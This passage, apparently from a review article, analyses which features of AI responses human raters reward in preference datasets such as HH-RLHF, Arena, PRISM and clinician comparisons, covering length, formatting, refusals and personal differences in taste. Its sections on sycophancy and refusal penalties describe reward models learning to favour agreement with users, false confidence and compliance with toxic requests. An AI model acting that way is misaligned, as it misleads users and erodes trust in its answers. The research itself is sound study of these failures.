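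| Harder to read | 52.7% | 60.5% |
| Lower type-token ratio | 53.7% | 61.7% |
| More positive sentiment | 52.4% | 59.4% |
| More numbers | 53.3% | 63.5% |

The rules make no prediction when the two responses are too similar, and the rule about numbers applies to only 7% of HH-RLHF pairs. Even so, none of these rules does much better than chance on HH-RLHF. One likely reason for the contrast with MT-Bench is that MT-Bench compares strong models such as GPT-4 with weaker ones. If the stronger models also write more, length will predict the winner even if raters don't care about it.

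Lists of offensive words worked better on HH-RLHF. Rejected responses contained 221 of these words and chosen responses contained 139. Picking the response with fewer gave a prediction in only 1.3% of pairs, and was right in 60% of those. Length can't explain the difference, because the chosen responses were longer and would otherwise be expected to contain more of these words. In UltraFeedback, the chosen responses contained slightly more words from a list of harmful terms, but this may be because they were longer, since the counts weren't adjusted for length.

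The UltraFeedback results describe GPT-4's choices, which may differ from people's. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a language-model judge's score as a multiple of the human score plus a weighted sum of features such as length and sentiment. If the weight on length is zero, the judge and people reward length equally, though both may still favor longer responses. Separating the human score from the feature sum requires human votes on the same responses, which the UltraFeedback labels don't include.

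### A surprising gain from four features

Oprea and Bâra also found that simple features by themselves are only weakly related to which response was chosen in HH-RLHF. Chosen responses were 2.9 words longer on average, and being chosen had a correlation of 0.017 with sentiment and −0.007 with politeness markers. Yet their best reward model improved greatly when they gave it four features alongside the text.

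| Input to the best model | AUC | Accuracy on pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text only | 0.74 | 72% |
| Text and refusal flag | 0.76 | 74% |
| Text and length | 0.77 | 75% |
| Text and similarity to the prompt | 0.79 | 77% |
| Text and toxicity score | 0.80 | 78% |
| Text and all four | 0.84 | 83% |

AUC is the chance that a preferred response scores higher than a rejected one. Oprea and Bâra attribute the gain to interactions, in which a feature with no effect on average can still help in combination with other features or with the text. This is possible, since a refusal might be preferred when the request is dangerous but rejected when it is harmless.

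Several details make the size of the gain hard to believe. A program computes all four features from the prompt and response, which the network already reads, so the features can only make existing information easier to use. Length adds three percentage points of accuracy, although picking the longer response is right only 52% of the time. The refusal flag is positive for 72–73% of both chosen and rejected responses, which is too many for it to be detecting only real refusals. HH-RLHF stores each reply together with the conversation before it, and some of the measurements may have covered both.

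The final accuracy is also remarkably high. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) report an accuracy of about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on HH-RLHF. Oprea and Bâra's model, with about 435 million parameters, matches that figure from text alone and beats it by 11 points when given four extra numbers. If the raters agreed with one another as often as InstructGPT's contractors did (72.6%), even a model that always identified the more popular response would be right at most 84% of the time.

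Oprea and Bâra give no margins of error and don't report a model trained on the four features alone or on shuffled copies of them. Shuffled features should produce no gain, so a gain from them would indicate a fault in training or testing. Without these checks, the result is weak evidence that surface features contain information that neural reward models don't capture. The correlations near zero are easier to accept because the weak-supervision study found similarly small effects for length and sentiment in the same dataset.

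### Nouns, punctuation and politeness

There is very little evidence on how part-of-speech shares, character shares and politeness markers affect people's choices between AI responses, although all three are standard tools for analysing text. No published study appears to report weights for part-of-speech or character shares in any of the large preference datasets.

The closest study is *Chatbots language design* (2021), which asked people to choose between a chatbot's original answers and modified versions. The researchers fitted a regression to the 4,718 choices, using a penalty that removes weak predictors, and looked at which linguistic features remained in most repetitions. People tended to prefer answers with more coordinating conjunctions (such as "and"), more attributive adjectives (such as "old" in "the old town"), and fewer nouns. These features mattered for all three qualities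 that participants judged, including user experience.

These weights don't show that people dislike nouns. The original answers had more nouns than the modified ones, but also more conjunctions, adjectives and relative clauses. The weight on a feature that distinguishes the two versions can reflect anything else that changed between them. The answers also date from 2021 or earlier, before chatbots wrote long answers full of headings and lists.

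The only results on the mix of characters are the counts of numbers above, which are not adjusted for length. Nobody seems to have tested the shares of capital letters, digits or punctuation.

Researchers have shown more interest in politeness, but they have estimated few weights for it. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025), evaluators preferred replies written by a language model to replies written by people in 66% of trials. The replies differed in many ways besides politeness, so this figure doesn't give a weight for "please" or "thank you". *It's How You Ask* (2026) measured the density of politeness markers in AI responses, along with a formality score based on parts of speech, but did so to study gender bias and collected no preferences. Politeness markers and formality are therefore easy to measure, but a regression relating them to choices is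 missing.

Oprea and Bâra's correlation of −0.007 is the only direct result for politeness markers in a large preference dataset. It suggests that counting polite words would not help predict choices in HH-RLHF. Raters may still care about courtesy, because a marker can help in one conversation and irritate in another.

### Agreement with the user

Sharma and colleagues used GPT-4 to measure qualities that are hard to count. For each of 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, they asked it which response was more truthful, polite, concise and so on. Each of the 23 features was +1 if response A had more of the quality, −1 if response B did, and 0 if neither did.

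They then fitted a Bayesian logistic regression, which combines a prior assumption about the weights with the data. The prior was that every weight is probably close to zero and equally likely to be positive or negative. The regression gives a range of plausible values for each weight. Because the prior pulls estimates towards zero, the true associations may be somewhat larger than reported.

Sharma and colleagues investigated whether human preferences could explain sycophancy, the tendency of AI assistants to seek people's approval in unwanted ways. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest features, though an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also helped. Raters therefore seemed to reward both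 accuracy and agreement, which conflict when the user is wrong. These results were early evidence that human preferences could explain sycophancy.

A response that is slightly better in many ways can have a large overall advantage. Using a weighted sum of all 23 named features, the regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices in this dataset, about as many as the 52-billion-parameter reward model.

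Sharma and colleagues checked the weights by leaving out a sixth of the data at a time, and by removing one feature at a time to simulate the effect of an unmeasured quality. The overall pattern held in both tests. However, removing a known feature only partly shows how an unmeasured one would affect the weights. The features included GPT-4's judgments of concision and thoroughness, but not word count.

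GPT-4's judgments could also influence one another. If it finds one response better overall, it may also rate that response as more truthful, better written and more relevant. This halo effect would help the regression predict the preferred response but make it harder to tell which quality mattered. The researchers found similar results with features rated by Claude 2, so the results are not specific to GPT-4, but both models could share the same tendency.

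### Features learned from the data

Sharma and colleagues could only find preferences for features on their list. Movva and colleagues developed a method that generates its own features, and they applied it to seven datasets. They first removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, so their results mostly concern advice, opinion, conversation and creative writing.

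The method first converts each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that a neural network computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Subtracting one response's list from the other's gives a numerical description of how the two differ, but the individual numbers have no readable meaning.

To find readable features, Movva and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on these differences. It had to describe each difference with 32 numbers, of which only about four could be non-zero on average. Under this restriction, the reconstruction is most accurate if each number captures a difference that recurs in many pairs, such as one response having lists and the other not. The autoencoder's input doesn't include which response won, so at this stage it finds measurable preferences rather than expressed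 ones.

To name each feature, Movva and colleagues had GPT-5 describe what distinguished the responses in five pairs where the feature's value was very high. A smaller model then judged which response in each of 300 other pairs better fitted the description. The researchers kept a description only if these judgments correlated with the feature's actual values.

Finally, they fitted a separate logistic regression for each feature:

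$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell).$$

Here $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$, $\beta_j$ is the feature's weight, and $\ell$ is the difference in word count. They also converted each weight into a change in win rate with length held fixed. The table lists some of the largest and most revealing changes, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
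| --- | --- | --- |
| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold | +19 |
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Gives direct, practical suggestions | +36 |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| HH-RLHF | Is uncertain or evasive | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
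| PRISM | Gives an informative answer of several sentences | +44 |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

PRISM contains conversations with 21 language models about values and contentious topics, and its raters also stated their priorities in a survey. Community Alignment gave its raters the same instructions, but a single language model wrote all four responses to each prompt and was told to make them express different values. The Reddit data come from comments written by people and the votes those comments received.

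Each regression contains only one feature and length, so the effects can't be added up. "Refuses the request" and "cautious, noncommittal framing" (−21 points) overlap, and part of each effect may belong to the other. The regressions also don't control for which language model wrote the response. Controlling for this greatly reduced the weight on bold in the French votes, so the +19 points for formatting on Arena probably partly reflect better models. One model wrote every response in Community Alignment, so differences between models can't explain the preference for lists there. This makes the dataset some of the best observational evidence that raters like lists, although responses with lists may still have differed in content.

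In HH-RLHF, Movva and colleagues found a penalty for uncertain responses, which supports one of Sharma and colleagues' findings, that authoritative responses had an advantage. A reward model could learn from either pattern to reward confidence, even when the honest answer is "I don't know".

### How much the learned features explain

Movva and colleagues tested how much of the raters' behaviour these features capture by predicting choices from all of a dataset's features together. The average AUC was 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a neural reward model with three billion parameters. Since guessing gives 0.5, the features achieved about two-thirds of the neural model's improvement over chance. A regression on the full embeddings was only slightly better than the features, so most of the gap arose before the autoencoder step.

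Results varied widely around this average. The features achieved 93% of the neural model's improvement on Arena, 77% on PRISM and only 30% on HH-RLHF. The last figure is surprising because Sharma and colleagues matched a neural reward model on part of HH-RLHF with 23 named features. This may be because GPT-4, in their study, read the conversation and judged whether each response was relevant and true, whereas the embeddings covered only the responses. Adding the prompt to the embeddings didn't help, but an embedding may be too crude to show whether an answer fits a question. If so, HH-RLHF choices do follow qualities that people can name, but recognizing these qualities requires judgment, and differences in topic or style reveal little about them.

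*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied the same gap in human judgments made outside AI training, such as which papers a conference accepts and which jokes get upvotes. It compared programs that check a text, written criteria that a language model applies, and networks trained directly on the outcomes. In every field, the written criteria predicted better than the programs, and the trained networks predicted best. The written criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, but between 61% and 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. Text features are therefore likely to miss more in creative tasks than in practical ones.

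Movva and colleagues also tested whether their features correspond to reasons that people give, using written explanations that some Community Alignment raters had provided for their choices. In 5,000 pairs, a language model judged that about 60% of the explanations mentioned at least one of the features most active for that pair, compared with a third for randomly chosen inactive features. People often can't say accurately why they preferred something, so this agreement shows that the features are meaningful but not that they caused the choices.

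### Preferences that change sign

Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so Movva and colleagues needed another way to compare datasets. They picked features general enough to appear in several datasets. For 10,000 response pairs from each dataset, they had a language model judge which response had more of each feature. They then fitted the same kind of regression as before.

Several features had positive weights in some datasets and negative weights in others. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to win on Reddit and Arena but less likely to win in HH-RLHF. Arena's voters strongly preferred an informal tone, while in PRISM the same tone had the largest negative effect of all the features compared. A critical stance that emphasised bad consequences made a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit but less likely in Community Alignment.

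These reversals could reflect differences in subject matter rather than opposite personalities in the groups. PRISM's raters were discussing subjects such as abortion and religion, where a joke is riskier than in a thread about cooking. The datasets also differ in who the raters were, what they had to do, and who or what wrote the responses, so a weight reflects all of these conditions together.

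*Dataset Featurization* (2025) used another method for finding features and also obtained lists that differed between datasets. In HH-RLHF, educational content had the largest positive weight (0.283), and clear division into sections was also near the top (0.206). In the Reddit data, conveying surprise had the largest weight (0.217).

Developers who pool datasets risk averaging opposite preferences into a single weight that suits neither setting. A neural network might use the prompt to predict when jokes are welcome, but only if the prompts from the two sources differ in ways it can detect.

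### What the refusal penalty measures

The largest effect on Arena was a 31-point penalty for refusing a request. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs with the highest values of this feature, they found refusals of requests for toxic content, often next to a response that supplied it. Voters nearly always chose the response that complied. Responses that avoided sexual content also lost votes (−14 points), even after the researchers removed every pair that contained a refusal.

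The penalty partly reflects who was voting. Someone who asks for an explicit story on Arena also judges whether a refusal was appropriate. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025) found a related pattern in PRISM, where people who wrote more toxic prompts also gave higher ratings to toxic responses. Most people might approve of the refusals that Arena's voters rejected, but the votes of those who made the requests can't measure this.

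Raters in other datasets, who had different requests and instructions, showed the opposite preference. Responses that complied with violent or illegal requests lost 14 points in HH-RLHF. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety, responses that fulfilled a harmful request lost 34 points.

Movva and colleagues then tested whether the feature mattered for training. They swapped the labels on up to 1,000 Arena pairs with the highest values of the feature, so that the refusal became the preferred response. A reward model trained on the original votes picked the safe response in 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a standard test in which guessing would give 25%. A model trained after 1,000 swaps did so in 46.2%. Performance on other tests, including mathematics and following instructions, didn't change measurably.

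This is stronger evidence than a regression weight, because the researchers changed the data and got a different reward model. It shows that a small number of votes, from two releases with roughly 240,000 comparisons in total before filtering, had led the model to score unsafe responses above safe ones. The corrected model still failed more than half of the safety questions. It also no longer describes what Arena's voters want, because the swapped labels express the researchers' view of which response should have won.

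The same swaps also raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's leaderboard score by 112 points on the Elo-style scale and changed the scores of 16 of the 30 models by at least 50 points.

### Irrelevant sustainability

Community Alignment shows a 34-point penalty for emphasising sustainability, and the responses suggest that raters disliked having the topic raised when they had asked about something else. When one person asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, the losing response recommended renting or buying second-hand for the sake of the planet. When another wanted to build a first website, the losing response began with the environmental impact of web hosting. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, since about 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

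The way the dataset was built probably produced this pattern. Its language model had to write responses that expressed different values, and one way to do so is to bring up the environment whatever the question. Other weights fit this explanation. Responses did better if they didn't emphasise community ties (+20 points) or technology (+19), and if they avoided an economic framing (+14). People probably disliked the digressions rather than all of these subjects.

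Adding a feature for relevance to the regression would make the cause clearer. If raters penalised only irrelevant mentions, the weight on sustainability should then shrink towards zero, and it should be positive when someone asks how to reduce household emissions. The original data contains few such questions, so a reward model trained on it may learn to penalise any mention of the environment, even in a useful answer to a question about it.

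The weight varied with the rater's politics and country. Irrelevance may explain most of the average weight, but not why some raters minded more than others.

### A separate weight for each annotator

Because Community Alignment identifies its annotators, Movva and colleagues could estimate how much each weight varies from person to person. They assumed that the individual weights on a feature follow a normal distribution and estimated its mean and standard deviation.

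The weight on prose rather than lists varied most from person to person. Its mean was −0.37 and its standard deviation 0.42, while no other feature had a standard deviation above 0.22. For someone one standard deviation below the mean, the weight is −0.79, so one standard deviation more prose cuts a response's odds of being chosen by more than half. Someone one standard deviation above the mean has a weight of 0.05 and almost no preference between prose and lists. A developer who used the average weight for everyone would give both people lists.

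Movva and colleagues gave each frequent annotator a personal weight on this feature and left the others fixed. After learning from 16 of a person's conversations, the model's AUC on that person's other conversations rose by up to 1.1%. The gain is small, but the method lets a developer personalise formatting without also training the model to tell people what they want to hear about politics. Developers can't make that choice with a neural network that adapts to each user, because they can't easily see which preferences it has learned.

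### Clinicians' preferences and safety

Clinicians should be better than most raters at judging medical answers by their content rather than their presentation. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) collected 26,804 comparisons of responses from 13 language models, made by more than 736 clinicians in at least 28 countries. The clinicians didn't know which model had written each response. They also scored responses from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including accuracy and harmlessness, where a negative score means a clinically significant problem.

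Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety. The model that clinicians preferred most, GPT-OSS 120B, received a failing score for harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, while Llama 3.3 70B, which ranked second to last in preference, failed in only 6.8%. Across the 12 models with published scores, preference barely correlates with the harmlessness failure rate (about −0.06). The paper's figure gives a correlation of −0.61, which doesn't match these scores.

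But the models did not all answer the same questions. Some had to interpret electrocardiograms, where nearly 90% of all responses had a significant problem, and others were given none. A model's failure rate depends heavily on which questions it answered, whereas a preference score compares responses to the same case. The two measures could therefore rank the models differently even if clinicians always chose the safer response.

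A fairer test uses the 5,168 comparisons in which the same clinician chose between two responses and scored both.

| Criterion | Chosen response scored higher | Same score | Chosen response scored lower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |

Elhassan and colleagues emphasise that in 46% of comparisons the chosen response was no better on harmlessness, but nearly all of these were ties. When the scores differed, clinicians chose the more harmless response about 93% of the time and the more accurate one about 97% of the time. These percentages may be inflated, since someone who has just picked a response may score it generously to match. Still, the comparisons give little evidence that clinicians knowingly preferred dangerous answers. Clinicians could have missed errors in well-presented answers, but their own scores would not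 reflect those errors.

The study also compared how well different groups of features predicted the choices. It used pseudo-R², which is 0 for a model that only guesses and approaches 1 as the predictions become certain and correct. Accuracy and harmlessness together reached 0.551, a group labelled "surface" reached 0.588, and all the features together reached 0.731. Adding the surface group to accuracy and harmlessness raises the figure by only 0.18, so the two groups overlap a great deal.

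The "surface" group contains response length but also, unusually, the clinicians' ratings of clarity and completeness. Completeness is a matter of substance, since a medical answer that leaves out a warning sign is incomplete. The study doesn't report how well length alone predicts choices, so the 0.588 can't show that doctors were swayed by appearances.

Refusals and advice to seek further care barely predicted choices, with a pseudo-R² of 0.0002. This is compatible with the heavy penalty for refusals on Arena, because only a few per cent of the medical responses contained a refusal, and such rare features hardly affect the overall fit.

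Winning responses tended to be longer. Long responses also failed far more often on accuracy, with 49.6% receiving a failing score compared with 24.1% of short ones. This gap doesn't show that clinicians preferred more dangerous answers, because it compares responses to different cases, and difficult cases probably lead to both longer answers and more mistakes. Clinicians chose the response to which they gave the lower accuracy score in only 2.1% of comparisons. They would have done so often if the longer response in a pair were usually the less accurate one, since they tended to choose longer responses.

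## Differences between raters and what they say they want

A feature's average weight may describe few of the raters behind it. For example, Movva and colleagues found that some annotators strongly preferred lists while others hardly cared. Raters may also reward things they never say they want. Researchers can study both problems with PRISM, because its participants described their priorities before they rated any responses.

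### Stated priorities and ratings in PRISM

In the PRISM survey of late 2023, participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to show how much various qualities of an AI response mattered to them. On average, they rated helpfulness (89.6) and factuality (88.7) highest and reflecting their own values (54.2) lowest. Each participant then held up to seven conversations. At the start of each, up to four language models answered the same prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* compares the priorities of 1,396 participants with their ratings of 29,347 of these first answers.

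The regression gives each conversation its own baseline, so it uses only the differences between answers within a conversation. Ratings of 90, 80, 70 and 60 from a generous rater are therefore equivalent to ratings of 50, 40, 30 and 20 from a strict one. The regression also controls for which language model wrote each answer and where the answer appeared on the screen.

The researchers designed seven of their twelve features to stand in for a quality in the survey. The survey had no slider for the other five. The weights are in rating points per standard deviation.

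| Feature | What the program measures | Matching quality in the survey | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance to prompt | Similarity in meaning between response and prompt | Helpful and relevant | 3.69 |
| Coherence | Absence of cut-off endings, invented dialogue and repetition | Well written and coherent | 1.58 |
| Similarity to self-description | Similarity in meaning to the participant's account of themselves | Reflects my values | 0.83 |
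| Viewpoint markers | Phrases such as "on the other hand" | Summarises several viewpoints | 0.65 |
| Caution markers | Phrases such as "be careful" | Safe | 0.05 |
| Lexical diversity | MTLD | Creative and inspiring | −0.07 |
| Informational density | Numerals and mid-sentence capitalised words per 100 words | Factual and informative | −0.51 |
| Length | Logarithm of the word count | None | 5.56 |
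| Lists and headings | Number of list, heading and bold lines (logged) | None | 1.93 |
| Positive sentiment | Score from a rule-based program | None | 0.19 |
| Validation phrases | Phrases such as "great question" | None | 0.09 |
| Refusal language | Phrases such as "as an AI" | None | −2.14 |

The length weight is modest compared with the 52-point gap between the best and worst answers in a typical conversation. The five features missing from the survey explain slightly more of the variation in ratings than the seven that match survey items. All twelve, together with the model and position terms, explain about a quarter of that variation.

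Later turns in the conversations are a stricter test because the participant rated two answers from the same language model. The length weight was still positive (1.84), so differences in quality between models can't fully explain it. But the weights from the first turn predicted the higher-rated answer in only 54.8% of these pairs.

The weights also varied by topic. In conversations about controversial topics, the length weight was 1.68 points higher than in conversations with no set topic, and the penalty for refusal language was 1.18 points smaller. Participants may have been more forgiving when a chatbot declined to take sides on a divisive question.

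### Text proxies and perceived qualities

Some of these weights seem to conflict with the survey. Participants rated factuality as very important, but informational density has a slightly negative weight. They also rated safety as important (80.5), but caution markers have almost no weight. Either people don't reward what they say they want, or these features don't measure factuality and safety.

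To find out which, the researchers tested whether people who care more about a quality also reward it more. They let each person's weight depend on that person's priorities:

$$\text{weight}_{ik} = \beta_k + \gamma_k S_{ik}.$$

Here $S_{ik}$ is how important person $i$ said quality $k$ was, compared with that person's other priorities. The comparison has to be relative because many participants put several sliders near the top. $\beta_k$ is the weight for someone who gives the quality average importance, and $\gamma_k$ is how much that weight rises with each standard deviation of stated importance. If the sliders reflect what people reward, $\gamma_k$ should be positive.

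The answer depended on whether the researchers measured the seven qualities with text proxies or with a questionnaire. Participants filled in the questionnaire after each conversation, rating their preferred first answer on each quality.

| Measure of the quality | Average $\gamma$ | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text proxy, such as informational density for factuality | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Weighted sum of all twelve features, fitted to predict how participants perceived the quality | 0.33 | 0.14 |
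| Other participants' average perception of the language model that wrote the response | 0.85 | 0.23 |

People who said they valued a quality gave higher ratings to language models that other people perceived as strong on it, but not to responses that scored well on the matching text proxy. For factuality, $\gamma$ was 0.71 with other people's perceptions and −0.36 with the proxy, informational density, though the second value could be due to chance.

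A general liking for good models can't explain this. Perceptions of the seven qualities are correlated, so a model that seems factual usually seems helpful too. But when the researchers mismatched priorities and qualities, such as the importance of safety and perceived creativity, the average $\gamma$ was −0.06, compared with 0.93 for the correct pairs with no other measures in the regression.

Perceptions may still have had an unfair advantage over text proxies. Averaging many people's perceptions reduces noise, while a phrase count from a single short answer is very noisy. The perceptions also describe whole language models, so participants may have been rewarding something else about those models. The weighted sum of features falls between the two, and the data can't clearly distinguish it from either. Even 0.85 is a small adjustment compared with the length weight of 5.56.

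Readers should therefore interpret each feature as a measure of the text itself, not of the quality its name suggests. The near-zero weight on caution markers means that phrases such as "be careful" made little difference to ratings. It doesn't mean that people are indifferent to safety, because caution markers were unrelated to how safe participants found an answer (a standardised association of −0.01). Informational density was almost unrelated to how factual an answer seemed (0.01), and length was more closely related (0.09). Only coherence and viewpoint markers clearly tracked the qualities they stood for.

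All these associations are small, partly because participants rated only the answers they had preferred and gave most of them high marks. Still, before concluding that raters do or don't reward safety, a researcher needs evidence that the feature tracks safety, such as independent human ratings of the same responses.

Asking people for their reasons would not have exposed the role of length. Participants also rated how much each quality had influenced their choice. These ratings closely followed how well they thought the answer did on that quality (0.55), and were nearly unrelated to its length once the regression included that perception (0.026). Someone may sincerely report choosing an answer because it was informative, without noticing that its length helped make it seem informative.

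### Requests for shorter answers

Participants could also comment on each conversation in their own words. The phrase rules detected requests for shorter answers from 7% of participants and for longer or more detailed answers from 24%, but missed most requests.

Unlike the sliders, these comments predicted how much a person rewarded length. For each participant, the researchers took the share of other conversations with a request for shorter answers and subtracted the share with a request for longer ones. A score one standard deviation higher went with a length weight 0.78 points lower. Extrapolating from this, someone who asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations would have a length weight about six points lower than someone who made no such requests. That would cancel the average preference for length but not reverse it by much.

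The association remained when the researchers counted only comments from earlier conversations, so people were not simply describing the ratings they had just given. People's relative priorities in the survey added no detectable information about the length weight. To learn how long a user wants answers to be, a developer would probably do better to ask about length than about broad qualities such as helpfulness.

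The researchers had not planned this analysis. Puzzlingly, requests in a conversation had no clear relation to that conversation's length weight. This may be because the comments covered the whole conversation, while the ratings covered only the first answers. People may also have asked for brevity when all the answers were too long, which reveals little about how they ranked those answers.

### Stable differences that short histories can't recover

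To compare people who use the rating scale differently, the researchers divided each person's ratings by the standard deviation of those ratings within conversations. On this scale, the average length weight is 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 across people. If individual weights are normally distributed, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers when the other features are equal.

Chance is unlikely to explain these differences. The test statistic for length was 103, but it never exceeded 8 in simulations where people had no lasting differences. Participants also differed in how they weighted refusal language, coherence, informational density, and lists and headings.

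However, the length weight varied as much from one conversation to the next (0.17) as it did between people. Participants had a median of six conversations and rated about four first answers in each, which is too little data to separate a lasting taste from a passing one. When the researchers randomly split each person's conversations in half and estimated the weights from each half, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.021. Simulations with lasting differences of the estimated size gave similarly low correlations, between 0.006 and 0.044. The low correlation is therefore compatible with the finding that some people dislike long answers, although six conversations are too few to identify them.

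Personal information should therefore do little to improve predictions, and the researchers confirmed this on held-out conversations. A linear model with the same weights for everyone ordered 65.8% of response pairs correctly. The table shows how much accuracy changed when they added information about the person and, for comparison, when they made one improvement that used no personal information.

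| Change to the model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Add the person's comments on other conversations | +0.13 |
| Add the person's taste for particular language models | +0.13 |
| Add feature weights from the person's other conversations | −0.02 |
| Add stated priorities | −0.23 |
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Use boosted trees, with no personal information | +1.11 |

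A gain of 0.13 points means one more correct prediction in about 770 pairs. Demographics made predictions worse, presumably because the model learned patterns that did not hold for new people. The gains did not clearly grow as the number of earlier conversations rose from one to five or more, though longer histories might help.

### Tasks and tastes in Arena votes

Arena has far more data than PRISM but much less about each person. The two public releases that Caoui used, covering parts of 2024 and 2025, have about 1.5 votes per identifiable user, which is too few to estimate personal weights. Like Movva and colleagues, Caoui assumed that individual weights follow a normal distribution, and inferred their spread from the votes as a whole. If everyone mildly likes bold text, a response with much more of it should win by a wide margin, but if tastes are divided, the vote stays close even when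 one response has far more bold text.

In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) fitted a similar model to 115,396 votes from the same releases. They added a control for factual accuracy, which a language model scored from 0 to 10 for every response. Both models include a score for each language model and let the weights vary with the prompt.

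| Feature | Caoui: mean | Caoui: spread | Fradkin and colleagues: mean | Fradkin and colleagues: spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 0.69 | 1.10 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Bold | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Has a table | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| Has emoji | 0.09 | 1.18 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Positive tone | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Negative tone | −0.34 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
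| Assertive wording | −0.04 | 0.30 | −0.05 | 0.41 |
| Tentative wording | −0.22 | 0.26 | −0.10 | 0.30 |

The weights are in log-odds. The weights for length, bold and reading ease are per standard deviation. The others compare responses that have the feature with responses that don't or, for tone and wording, with neutral responses.

On average, Arena's voters disliked tentative wording. In Caoui's model, it lowers a response's chance of winning from 50% to 45%, and the estimated effect is negative for every type of task. The penalty was about half as large in the study that held accuracy fixed, possibly because tentative responses are less accurate on average, though the two studies also differ in other ways. Assertive wording did slightly worse than neutral wording, so voters don't seem to have rewarded assertiveness either.

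The studies' results on negative tone conflict. In Caoui's data, the weight on negative tone was −0.03 when the model used the same weights for every prompt and −0.34 when the weights could vary by prompt. That would make sense if some users ask for insults and most others dislike them, as Chen and colleagues suspected. But Fradkin and colleagues also let weights vary by prompt and found no effect. Only about 2% of responses had a negative tone, and the studies used different language models to label it, so the average preference remains uncertain.

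Readability had little effect on average because it helped in some tasks and hurt in others. Caoui found similar reversals for formatting. Tables helped most when people wanted information or practical guidance, and sometimes counted against a response in writing tasks. Bold text helped in mathematics and information-seeking and made little difference elsewhere. Positive tone generally helped, but in coding it had no effect or a slightly negative one. Length had a positive weight in every type of task.

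For style, though, differences between users were larger than differences between prompts. Caoui found the reverse for the language models' abilities. People broadly agree that a knowledgeable model is valuable, and how much its knowledge matters depends mainly on the task, but they agree much less about how an answer should look and sound.

### Majorities and averages

Fradkin and colleagues estimate that, for a user with average tastes, a response with a table beats an otherwise identical one without it 54% of the time, yet 42% of users prefer the response without the table. They also estimate that 46% of users dislike emoji, although the average weight on emoji is positive. A developer who followed the average weights and added a table to every answer would make the answers worse for about four in ten users.

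People disagree much less about length. A user with average tastes chooses a response that is one standard deviation longer 60% of the time, and only 9% of users prefer shorter responses. Judging from the published percentiles, one standard deviation longer means roughly three times as many tokens. The PRISM estimates also imply a 9% share, although PRISM used much shorter answers and paid participants.

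Caoui's figures imply that about 26% of raters prefer shorter responses. The difference is most likely due to how length was measured. Caoui used the number of tokens, Fradkin and colleagues used the logarithm of that number, and the PRISM researchers used the logarithm of the number of words. An extra 200 tokens changes a short answer much more than a long one. In a model that gives every token the same value, this effect may look like a difference in people's tastes.

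The 60% figure also bears on whether length is only a proxy for content, because the length weight remained when accuracy was held fixed. But the judge scored factual accuracy, and an accurate answer can still leave out half of what the user needed. A second judge also often disagreed with the first judge's intermediate scores, and any differences in accuracy that the first judge missed could still add to the length weight. The result therefore rules out the simplest proxy explanation, but length could still be a proxy for completeness.

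Accuracy mattered most at the low end of the scale. A response scoring 7 beat one scoring 3 in 73% of comparisons, but a 10 beat a 7 only 57% of the time, a smaller advantage than one standard deviation of length gave. According to the model, 16% of users give accuracy no weight. That number depends on the assumption that nobody prefers inaccurate answers. Without it, a model in which 10% of users mildly prefer them fits the data equally well. Errors by the judge could account for some of the apparent indifference to accuracy.

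All these shares may overstate how much people differ. Fradkin and colleagues treated each vote as coming from a new person, and they point out that their spreads may therefore include changes in one person's taste from vote to vote. A user who wants a table in a phone comparison but not in a cover letter may look like two users with opposite preferences if the model's summary of the prompt doesn't distinguish the two tasks. In PRISM, such changes between conversations accounted for about half the variance in weights on length, but almost none of the variance in weights on lists and headings. Disagreement about formatting is therefore more likely than disagreement about length to reflect lasting differences between people.

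Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) report much greater disagreement in *Personalized Benchmarking*. They ranked language models separately for each of 115 frequent Arena voters and compared the results with the overall ranking. With Bradley-Terry scores, the average correlation was only 0.04. But some of these voters had cast 25 votes on about 20 models, so they had seen each model only two or three times. A model that won both its comparisons gets an infinite score, however slight the voter's preference. With Elo ratings, which change by a limited amount after each vote, the same votes gave an average correlation of 0.43, so the lower figure mostly reflects the method. To interpret even the higher figure, researchers would need to know how well the rankings would agree if everyone had the same tastes and cast as few votes as these voters did.

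### Whether ratings reflect preferences at all

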